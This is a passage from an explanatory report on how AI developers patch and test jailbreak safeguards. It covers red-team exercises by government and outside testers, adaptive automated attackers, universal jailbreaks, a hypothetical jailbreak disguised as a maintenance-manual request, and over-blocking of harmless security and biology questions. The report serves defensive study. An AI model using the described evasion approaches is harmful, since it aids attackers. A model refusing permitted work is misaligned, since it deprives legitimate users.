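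Staff also have to check the answer the user finally receives, since a blocked request may go to a fallback model that gives a harmful answer itself. Anthropic considered this for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), its classifiers fired consistently in every test of hacking ability, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as its fallback, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 could.

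The developer should next test the patch on variants of the attack. People who didn't build the patch should write them, and they should be kept out of the training data. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, a retrained classifier let variants through 16 times as often as the attacks it had trained on. Some variants should be long agentic tasks, because a patch that blocks a single answer may not stop an attack spread over many steps.

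The developer then reruns old attacks unrelated to the report. Attacks that failed before should still fail. If some that used to work now fail, the patch may have closed more than the reported hole. Before Fable 5's launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single requests for help with cyberattacks, and none worked, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. A developer can rerun a collection like this with little effort after every patch. But once a service blocks the whole collection, rerunning it can only show whether a patch has made things worse. Fable 5.1's classifiers already flag every harmful example in one of Anthropic's own test sets, so that set can't show further improvement.

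The old attacks should also cover subjects other than the one being patched, especially after a change to the weights. Without a system prompt, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9% of a set of harmful requests on 16 subjects, and Fable 5.1 to 94.7%. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against another recent model, Claude Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs. With the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 99.5%. Fable 5.1 is a new model, not a patch, but a hurried edit could cause the same kind of loss in a subject nobody was thinking about.

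The next test uses harmless requests close to the blocked subject. For hacking, these could come from Anthropic's list of benign uses, such as taking malware apart to see how it works or asking about historical flaws. Real requests are better than invented ones. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5. It made sense to sample from older models because people whose work Fable 5 kept blocking had probably stopped sending it to that model.

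Soon after Fable 5 came out, users found that it blocked some harmless requests. SC Media quotes an IBM security researcher who complained that the model refused even to read blog posts remotely connected to security. Another specialist found that asking for "secure code" triggered the safeguards. Even a developer patching in a hurry could test a few hundred such requests in an afternoon.

Finally, staff repeat the tests on the live service through every route customers use, including the website, the API, cloud resellers and coding tools, because a classifier can pass every laboratory test but gives no protection in a product that doesn't call it. In 2025, AISI found configuration errors at OpenAI that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

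A developer under time pressure will almost certainly test the patch against the reported attack, because the person who reported it will ask about it. The other tests are easier to skip, and the consequences of skipping them appear later.

| Skipped test | How the problem is likely to show up |
|---|---|
| Variants | A near-identical jailbreak turns up days later, or attackers use one and nobody notices |
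| Old attacks | A jailbreak that the developer fixed months ago works again |
| Harmless requests | Users complain or leave, and the model gets worse at ordinary work |
| Live service | The original attack still works in one product or on one cloud |

Skipping the tests on variants is probably the worst choice because, as with software patches, a remaining hole is likely to go unnoticed for much longer than a side effect. If there are only a few hours, running a small version of every test is better than running one or two thorough ones.

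### What a clean result proves

Suppose a developer runs an attack many times against the patched service and it never succeeds. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the service fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

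(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. After 3,000, it is 0.1%. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't confirm that. At 0.1%, an attacker making 100 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 63% at 1%. But a service that received a million attempts would still let through about 1,000 at the 0.1% rate.

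The bound rises with each failure the test finds, to about 4.7/*n* after one and 6.3/*n* after two. To support a claim that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, a developer needs about 300 trials with no failures, or about 475 with one. Anthropic reported a figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier but did not give the number of trials.

The rule also applies to harmless requests. If a classifier blocks none of 300, its false positive rate could still be 1%, which is far too high for most services. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 0.05% would take 6,000 harmless requests with none blocked.

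Trials have to be independent for any of this to work. Running 10 prompts 30 times each gives 300 results, but if the 30 runs of a prompt nearly always turn out the same way, the developer has learned about as much as it would from 10 trials. The upper bound is then about 26%, not 1%. (For so few trials, the exact formula is better than 3/*n*, which would give 30%.)

Even 3,000 independent trials are weak evidence of how well a patch will withstand an attacker who adapts. The bound applies to future attacks only if they and the test attacks are effectively random draws from the same collection, but real attackers choose which attacks to use. Suppose that one in every 1,000 ways of phrasing a request gets past the patch. A test of 300 random phrasings has a 74% chance of finding none that work. An attacker keeps trying until one works, then reuses it and perhaps posts it online, so the success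 rate rises from 0.1% to nearly 100% even though the service hasn't changed.

Fable 5's launch tests show how much the results can depend on whether the tester tries to evade the safeguards. The safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task when the tester made no attempt to evade them. Anthropic then used an automated attacker that could see when it was blocked and try something else, for up to 400 turns. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The tasks were mostly simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic ones.

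A large number of attempts doesn't solve this either. People in Fable 5's public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. If those had been independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 0.003%. But AISI's testers found a jailbreak that worked on multi-step tasks in about two days, although they didn't complete a long attack. Their skill evidently mattered much more than the number of attempts.

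### Outside checks of repairs

Outside testers are better placed to check a patch than the staff who wrote it, who are unlikely to think of the attack they overlooked and are eager to finish. The best evidence comes from the US and British government testers, CAISI and AISI, although most of it reaches the public through the companies whose products they tested.

Anthropic reported in June that CAISI had judged both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 favourably. This is reassuring about the safeguards as a whole, but it gives almost no information about the patch. If both versions did extremely well, the public can't tell how much the new classifier added. Anthropic's account also leaves out how many hours CAISI spent, whether it tried variants of the technique in Amazon's report, and how many harmless requests each version blocked. Anthropic has since promised to share new safeguards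 with the government for independent testing whenever it finds a significant jailbreak, so later checks may be more informative.

In the fastest documented repair, OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on the user's behalf, within one business day of CAISI reporting them. CAISI had begun looking for flaws in the product in July 2025. The two it found could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but after more work its team built an attack that succeeded about half the time.

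That speed probably isn't typical of jailbreak repairs, because OpenAI describes the two flaws as traditional software vulnerabilities, which CAISI combined with a weakness in the AI agent. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI, so the one day covers making the fix but not confirming that it worked.

OpenAI's work with AISI on biological misuse took much longer. It started in May 2025 and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, others to change how it enforced its rules, and others to train the classifiers further. OpenAI doesn't say how long each flaw took to fix.

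AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, switch off some of the safeguards, and keep testing without OpenAI banning its accounts. A real attacker without these advantages would have had more trouble finding some of the flaws. By the end, AISI judged that the whole system had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned.

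Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on its classifiers. Government testers found flaws before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of the flaws, used others to improve its classifiers and rebuilt part of its system in response to one. Anthropic doesn't say how long any of this took, so the two companies' accounts include only one repair time. NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, confirms that the companies made concrete improvements but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

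A configuration error can also prevent testers from verifying a patch. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic sessions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company then made several updates to the safeguards. But the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked.

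OpenAI released the model with that question open. Other outside testers had attacked the safeguards, and the launch version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that they had found and OpenAI had verified. This is useful evidence that the patches stopped known attacks by other teams, but it doesn't show that they stopped AISI's attack, or that AISI would have needed more than another six hours to find a new one. Rerunning the reported attack is the most basic test of a patch, so a developer should be very reluctant to launch before the person who found the attack has been able to do so.

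### The tests of Fable 5.1

Anthropic published its most detailed recent evidence in September 2026, in the system card for Fable 5.1. It had expanded its automated attacker's tasks since the Fable 5 launch and rerun the test on both models. An automated check verified whether the attacker had achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, which is a fairly good result given that Anthropic was also blocking fewer harmless requests.

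Three outside organisations tested the safeguards too.

| Tester | What it did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws | No universal jailbreak, and no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
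| Gray Swan, code test | An automated attacker on 24 files with known flaws | The model identified flaws, which Anthropic permits, but produced no working exploit |
| Gray Swan, chat test | The same attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones |

By the 3/*n* rule, finding no useful answers to 100 harmful questions puts an upper bound of 3% on the rate of useful answers, and finding no exploits in 24 files puts an upper bound of about 12% on the rate of exploits. The tests are stronger evidence than these bounds suggest in one way, because the attacker was trying to get round the safeguards. But the results apply only to that attacker and to questions like those.

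Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that Fable 5.1 had given only help that Anthropic's policy allows. In four of the sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without help from Fable 5.1. That may be right, but Anthropic could have tested this by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone, and it reports no such comparison. It would also be better if someone other than the developer decided which breaks count.

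Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because the rating also depends on how easy a jailbreak is to discover and use. A universal jailbreak that took an expert a month to find might not qualify.

AISI is not on the list of testers. Anthropic didn't let it test Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Of the outside testers whose work on Fable 5 was public at its launch, AISI had come closest to a universal jailbreak, so the other testers' results are weaker evidence without AISI's.

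### Does repeated patching make progress?

Testers with enough skill and time still break the safeguards of leading models. This could mean that patching is futile, because each fix only sends attackers looking for the next hole. There will probably always be one, according to CNAS, because a classifier learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a limited number of examples, and it will misclassify some requests. Etay Maor, who works on threat intelligence at the security company Cato Networks, described Fable 5's protections to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades". They slow attackers down, but the ones who worry Maor most have the time and money to keep trying.

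The other reading is that each patch makes the next attack harder. The best evidence is in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares two models released six months apart. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but finding one for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort on the later model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, probably for the same two models.

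A fortyfold increase is hard to dismiss, but it comes from two models on one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI notes that protection varies hugely between developers and between kinds of harmful request. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. The wide gap between leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is consistent with this. None of this isolates the effect of patches, because developers also built new kinds of classifier in those months. An emergency patch to an old classifier may achieve much less.

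The effort needed to find a jailbreak can also fall without any change to the safeguards. According to CNAS, a new technique that AISI developed in February 2026 made jailbreaks easier to find again. Two months later, AISI took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. Comparing this with the seven hours Davies reported reveals very little about progress, because the earlier figure was for biology and the later one for hacking, on different companies' models.

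Patching can be worthwhile even if it never makes attacks harder. Suppose someone publishes a new universal jailbreak every 20 days and the developer takes 2 days to fix each one. Attackers then have a working jailbreak 10% of the time. Without patches, the first jailbreak would keep working permanently. If patching also doubled the time between jailbreaks to 40 days, attackers would have a working one only 5% of the time. The view that patching is futile is therefore too strong for published jailbreaks, but it is more persuasive for skilled attackers who keep their methods secret, since a developer can't patch a jailbreak it hasn't found.

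To learn whether patches make attacks harder, researchers should measure how many hours experts need to break the safeguards before and after each patch. The testers, tasks, access and definition of success have to stay the same. AISI warned that the hours it spent on Fable 5 weren't a measure of how robust the safeguards were, because it had little time and was adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

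Trajectory Labs' work comes fairly close to such a comparison. Before Fable 5's launch, it took five days to get a working Firefox exploit out of Opus 4.8 with an early version of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says Trajectory Labs used the same tasks for Fable 5.1, where 74 hours of work produced no exploit without help from another model. If breaks occurred at a constant average rate, the 3/*n* rule would put the average time to a break at 25 hours or more. Five days is longer than that, so the two results are consistent with a large improvement, a small one or none.

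Measuring whether patches work properly would require several successful attacks on each version and a way to account for better attack tools. Suppose a team needs six hours to break a service in March, and a similar team needs six hours to break the patched version in September. Those times alone don't show whether the patches helped, because attack tools may have improved in between. If a third team attacks a saved copy of the March version in September and needs only two hours, the tools have improved, and the patches have made the September service three times as hard to break as it would have been without them. Developers could easily run this comparison because they keep their old classifiers.

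Hours alone could still be misleading, because a developer can make its service very hard to break by blocking almost everything. The false positive rate therefore has to stay about the same between versions, or at least be reported next to the hours. The number of moderation flags the testers set off also matters, since ten hours of work is a much greater obstacle if it would get an attacker banned 50 times than if nobody would notice.

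On present evidence, sustained work on safeguards does make attacks harder, at least for the subjects that the most careful developers defend best, but it is unknown whether a single emergency patch does. It would help if developers also reported how many new jailbreaks are variants of ones they already patched, as Stone did for software flaws. If most are, the developer is probably blocking examples of a weakness without removing it, and more patches of the same kind won't help much. Anthropic seems to have reached that conclusion about one of the universal jailbreaks in its 2025 account. The company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of patching that jailbreak alone.

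## Replacing the temporary fix with a lasting one

A patch can pass its tests and still be a poor permanent fix because it blocks far more than it needs to or covers only the reported attack. Replacing it takes weeks or months, and the urgency fades as soon as the attack stops working. The developer should therefore plan the replacement in the first days, while the problem still has everyone's attention.

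### Five steps and a schedule

The developer first stops the harm with a broad block, then narrows the block, repairs the cause, restores access to people who lost it, and removes the temporary block. Software teams do something similar when they apply a workaround before a patch. Each step needs a measurable condition for ending it, because otherwise the work tends to end when people stop complaining.

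Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a researcher tells an AI company about a jailbreak of its hosted model. The model will write code that disables the safety shut-offs on factory machinery if the request looks like a page from a maintenance manual. Control engineers also use the model every day to program these machines. The case and its numbers are invented.

| Step | What is in force | Owner | Expires | Condition for moving on |
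|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the harm | All questions about industrial controllers go to an older model that can't do the task | Incident lead on duty | 3 March | 300 varied trials of the reported attack, across every product, produce no harmful answer |
| Narrow the block | The same, while staff build a classifier | Head of the classifier team | 8 March | The classifier stops 300 variants written by other staff and blocks at most 10% of harmless questions from control engineers |
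| Repair the cause | The March classifier | Head of safeguards research | 31 May | With the March classifier off, a retrained one stops 300 new variants, withstands 40 hours of outside attack and blocks at most 1% of harmless questions |
| Restore access | The retrained classifier, for 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone | Product manager, though the head of safeguards research can stop the rollout | 14 June | Reviewers find no harmful answers at any stage, and harmless blocks stay under 1% |
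| Remove the temporary measure | The retrained classifier alone | One named engineer | 30 June | Every test written since March still passes after the engineer deletes the March classifier and the old fallback rule |

By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean trials put the failure rate below about 1%, at least for attacks like the ones tested.

While access is being restored, the March classifier should keep running without blocking anything, and a reviewer should read every request that it flags but the retrained classifier allows. Most of these will be harmless questions that the March classifier used to block by mistake, but some may be attacks that the retrained one misses, which complaints would never reveal.

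If the condition for lifting the block hasn't been met by the expiry date, the company should keep the block but pass the decision to someone more senior, who has to give a written reason and a new date. Renewing the block automatically would make the date pointless, and for a serious capability it would be reckless to let the block lapse automatically. After two renewals, say, the company should stop calling the measure temporary and defend it publicly as a policy.

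The dates matter most for the milder measures. If control engineers ask 20,000 harmless questions a day, sending everything to the older model for a week affects 140,000 of them. The March classifier blocks only 10%, but it would block 168,000 over the 12 weeks to 31 May. If everyone then forgot about it, it would block another 730,000 in the following year. A narrower block can do more damage in total than a broad one, because a broad block annoys so many people that somebody will probably insist on removing it.

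### The August biology update

Anthropic went through much of this sequence with Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, although it had planned the broad block before launch. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for other work. Otherwise it would have had to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. The update came out on 7 August, 59 days after launch. Because of the June suspension, the broad block affected users for only about 40 of those days.

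People could then ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms or explain school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways, both relative to the launch safeguards. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products, in its own testing. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the September model, gives 85% as the reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These measurements differ because the August figure also includes fallbacks that were correct.

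Suppose that out of 1,000 fallbacks at launch, 900 were for harmless questions and 100 were for questions that Anthropic still wants to block. If all fallbacks fell by 85%, 150 would remain. If only the harmless ones fell by 85%, 135 of them would remain along with the 100 correct ones, a total reduction of about 77%. Either way, most patients and students would notice a great improvement, but a virologist would notice very little.

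A drop in fallbacks also doesn't prove that the classifier became more accurate, because loosening the threshold alone could have caused it. Anthropic says that the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful purposes, but also that it moved the boundary and so reduced the safety margin. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to publish false positives and false negatives for the old and new classifiers on the same test.

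The August announcement gives no false negative rate. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99% of the time, which would let through 100 of every 10,000 such requests, or 95%, which would let through 500.

The omission matters more because the newly allowed questions are not all as far from weapons as lab results and homework. Anthropic itself warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The share of disguised requests that pass as medical or educational is therefore the important number, and the one most likely to have changed when the margin shrank.

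Fable 5.1 came out in September with the same biology safeguards but greater biological capabilities. Anthropic found that, without the classifiers or a system prompt, it also responded appropriately less often than the previous model in long test conversations about biological weapons. The system prompt of Anthropic's chat service helped close that gap. But the classifier had been tested in August with a weaker and slightly less compliant model, so those results alone couldn't show that it was adequate for Fable 5.1.

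### The September cybersecurity update

On 1 September, Anthropic announced that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average from its cybersecurity safeguards than from the previous safeguards on Fable 5. In the announcement's opening summary, Anthropic calls this 60% fewer false positives, which is a stronger claim because an intervention can also be correct.

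Some of the interventions disappeared because Anthropic changed its policy. Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws, which Fable 5's safeguards largely blocked. If a share *s* of the old interventions were for work that is now allowed, and that work no longer triggers the classifier, then the reduction in the remaining interventions is

*r* = 1 − 0.4/(1 − *s*).

If *s* is 30%, the other interventions fell by 43%. If it is 50%, they fell by 20%, and if it is 60%, the policy change accounts for the whole drop. Anthropic hasn't published *s*.

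The baseline may also make the improvement look larger. The "previous safeguards" presumably include the classifier that Anthropic added in July, which flagged more harmless coding requests than the launch version did. If so, part of the 60% reduction came from undoing the side effects of that emergency patch, and the reduction since the June launch is smaller.

The tests in Fable 5.1's system card suggest that the classifier improved too. It interrupted less of the defensive work that Anthropic had never meant to block, and it didn't become noticeably easier to break, so the improvement doesn't seem to have come just from a looser threshold.

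Evidence on false negatives is better here than for biology, since the classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's test set. But Anthropic chose those examples, and a perfect score on a fixed set is weak evidence of the false-negative rate in real traffic.

| | Biology, 7 August | Cybersecurity, 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Reported reduction | About 85% fewer fallbacks | About 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session |
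| Baseline | Safeguards at the June launch | "Previous" safeguards on Fable 5, probably including the July classifier |
| Change in what is allowed | Smaller safety margin, while professional dual-use research stays blocked | Searching source code for flaws becomes allowed |
| Published evidence on false negatives | No rate in the announcement | All harmful examples flagged in Anthropic's own test |

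The policy changed more than the announcement suggests. In July, Anthropic said it wanted to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. The September rule depends instead on the form of the code. Fable 5.1 may examine source code, which programmers write and read, but not binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually ship their products. Anthropic's reasoning is that defenders normally have the source code, while attackers often have only the binary.

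A classifier can apply this rule much more easily, because it can detect which kind of code the user has supplied but not whether another model would have found the same flaw. But the rule protects open-source software poorly, since attackers can download the code too, and some of that software is as widely used as Log4j.

Anthropic's capability tests give the new rule some support. In one test, models had to find and exploit flaws in open-source software. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, at least crashed the program in 78.7% of trials. Opus 5, which Anthropic already allowed to look for flaws, reached 79.4%. The models differed much more at writing exploits. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. If Fable 5.1 adds little to Opus 5's ability to find flaws but is much better at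 writing exploits, it makes sense to let it look for flaws and block it from writing exploits.

However, every program in the first test had a known way to crash it, so the test may leave out flaws that only the strongest model could find. Those were the flaws Anthropic was worried about in July.

Two months after releasing the July classifier, Anthropic allowed most of the flaw-finding that the classifier was meant to stop. This was closer to accepting Katie Moussouris's argument against blocking such work than to making a technical repair. Anthropic didn't say in its September announcement whether it had deleted or retrained the July classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether the last step of the sequence took place.

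Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives some idea of how much the remaining safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have identical weights, so most of the five-point gap probably comes from tasks that the safeguards interrupted.

### Trusted access

Better classifiers can't fully solve the problem of dual-use work, because a professional and a criminal may send the same request. Anthropic wrote in July that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, and that it expected to block such work until it could limit access to "known good actors". It gave no date for lifting the block.

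Anthropic began in April by choosing a small group of partners itself, but by October security teams could apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October, has three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red.

| Programme and level | Who can apply | What it is for | Main entry conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
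| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Identity check; organisations also attest to multi-factor login and weekly replacement of software keys |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Evidence of established testing work, background checks, phishing-resistant login |
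| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfers | The same security controls plus managed devices, and a review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
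| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments | Company review, with separate approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model |

The evidence Anthropic wants for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. If a smaller firm has neither, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

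Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. Specialized Access has no target time. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every access level.

OpenAI sets stricter conditions for stronger models. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but a customer needs Daybreak Red for GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's Codex app, the reduced refusals are also off until the user switches them on. This is a sensible precaution, because an approved person who is writing a web page doesn't need fewer safeguards.

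Trusted access took longer to reach biologists. In late August Anthropic was still limiting biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for the company's strongest model through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI has a similar programme for selected institutions that already have contracts with it, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers.

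Trusted access is a lasting fix for dual-use skills because it adds information that no classifier can get from the request. It also makes each approved account worth stealing. If a programme has 1,000 organisations with 75 users each, and each account has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, the developer should expect about 75 stolen accounts a year, each with access to exploit development. This is why the entry conditions cover logins and devices as much as character. Both companies are tightening these conditions. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login even for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived keys.

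Anthropic asks organisations that apply to attest that these controls are in place, so it relies partly on their word. It also requires data retention for everyone in the programme, except organisations that already have an exemption, so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and combines them with its other safeguards.

The checks can also fail on the developer's side. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for individual Daybreak Blue users, which was meant to spare legitimate users from emergency restrictions. It made an emergency repair, removed access from the affected accounts, including those of some legitimate users, and told those people to apply again. OpenAI apologised and called the fault its own error.

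Small defenders are still at a disadvantage. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Defense Access now includes Mythos models and has no default limit on users, so for organisations it resolves much of Moussouris's complaint about being shut out of Mythos 5. It doesn't help people on free plans, or volunteers who maintain important software and don't want to give an AI company a passport scan.

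### Repairs in the next model

Classifiers and vetting leave the dangerous capability in the weights. To build a model without it, the developer can remove the relevant material from the data before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien (not the O'Brien who led *Deployment corrections*), Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

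The researchers filtered the data in stages. A quick search flagged documents containing terms linked to biological threats, and a small language model then selected which of those to keep. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The resulting models contained far less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and performed no worse on unrelated ones.

The filtered models also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. This is much better than unlearning has achieved. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the roughly 550 billion used in the original training, and a well-equipped attacker could train on more, though finding the text would be the main obstacle.

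Filtering works only on a model that hasn't been trained yet. The filter is inexpensive, but training a leading model from scratch takes months and costs a great deal. An update that starts from the old weights would keep whatever the model had already learned. In an emergency, filtering is therefore a realistic repair only if the developer was about to train a new model anyway.

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs, takes somewhat less compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, also from 2025, Lee, Foote and colleagues first trained a model that had an unwanted skill to imitate one that had never learned it. The outputs came to match, but a little further training brought the skill back, so it had survived in the weights. When they trained a new model with random weights on the same outputs, the skill was much harder to restore, because the new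 model had copied only the teacher's outputs and had no hidden skill in its weights.

Training a completely new model is expensive, so they developed a compromise called UNDO. The developer unlearns the dangerous subject, damages the weights with random noise, and then trains the damaged model to imitate the undamaged unlearned one. The damaged weights are

*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*) · *θ*_unlearned + *α* · *β* · *N*,

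where *N* is a set of random weights and *β* sets their scale. If *α* is 0, nothing changes and the hidden skill survives. If *α* is 1, the model starts again from pure noise. Values in between destroy more of the hidden skill as *α* rises, but the model then needs more training to recover its useful abilities.

At its strongest setting, UNDO made a removed skill about as hard to restore as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data would have. It used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would take, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. The saving is useful, but if retraining took 100 days, UNDO would still take 60 to 80 on the same machines, which is much too slow for an emergency.

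The strongest results also come from small models and simple skills, such as forgetting multiplication while keeping addition. Lee and colleagues found that UNDO made unlearning harder to reverse on the WMDP questions about weapons too, but nobody has shown that it works on a model the size of Fable 5. A distilled model inherits anything the unlearned model still reveals. If rewording a question gets the answer out of the unlearned model, the distilled model may learn that answer as well.

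Neither filtering nor unlearning can remove every dangerous capability. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so web search weakens filtering just as it weakens unlearning. Removing hacking manuals from the training data wouldn't stop a model from finding software flaws, because it learns that skill largely from ordinary code. A model may also combine harmless knowledge into an ability that nobody taught it, as Anthropic's models did with virus shells.

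Like unlearning, filtering looks most promising for specialised facts that are hard to find elsewhere. For biology it conflicts with trusted access, because Fable and Mythos share their weights and filtering would remove the knowledge from both. Anthropic would have to train a second model for the vetted scientists, which gives it a strong reason to keep relying on classifiers.

### How the sequence goes wrong

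Once the emergency is over, often nobody is responsible for removing a temporary block. Whoever removes it will be blamed if an attack follows, but nobody is blamed when the model doesn't answer a harmless question. Each employee is therefore safer leaving the block in place, even when that is bad for the company and its users. Assigning one engineer to remove it helps only if that engineer has time set aside for the job and a manager who expects it done.

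Anthropic reduced both of Fable 5's broad blocks within three months, so this failure isn't inevitable. In June it had told Axios that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. A target date would have been more useful to a biologist deciding whether to wait or buy a competitor's model.

Patches also accumulate. Suppose a developer adds ten emergency classifiers in a year, each of which blocks 1% of harmless requests. If their mistakes are independent, the service blocks about 9.6% of harmless requests, but the owner of each classifier sees only its 1% and thinks that acceptable. The developer should measure the whole set. It can then retrain its main classifier on the temporary classifiers' training examples as well as its own, and delete the temporary ones.

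Patches can also contradict later decisions. If Anthropic had left the July classifier unchanged, it would have kept blocking flaw-finding that the September policy allows. Both companies warn that approved security staff may still run into blocks on permitted work. Similarly, when Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology questions, users got better answers, but a disguised attacker would have got them too. A developer should therefore repeat its capability tests on every new fallback model, even if the classifier stays the same.

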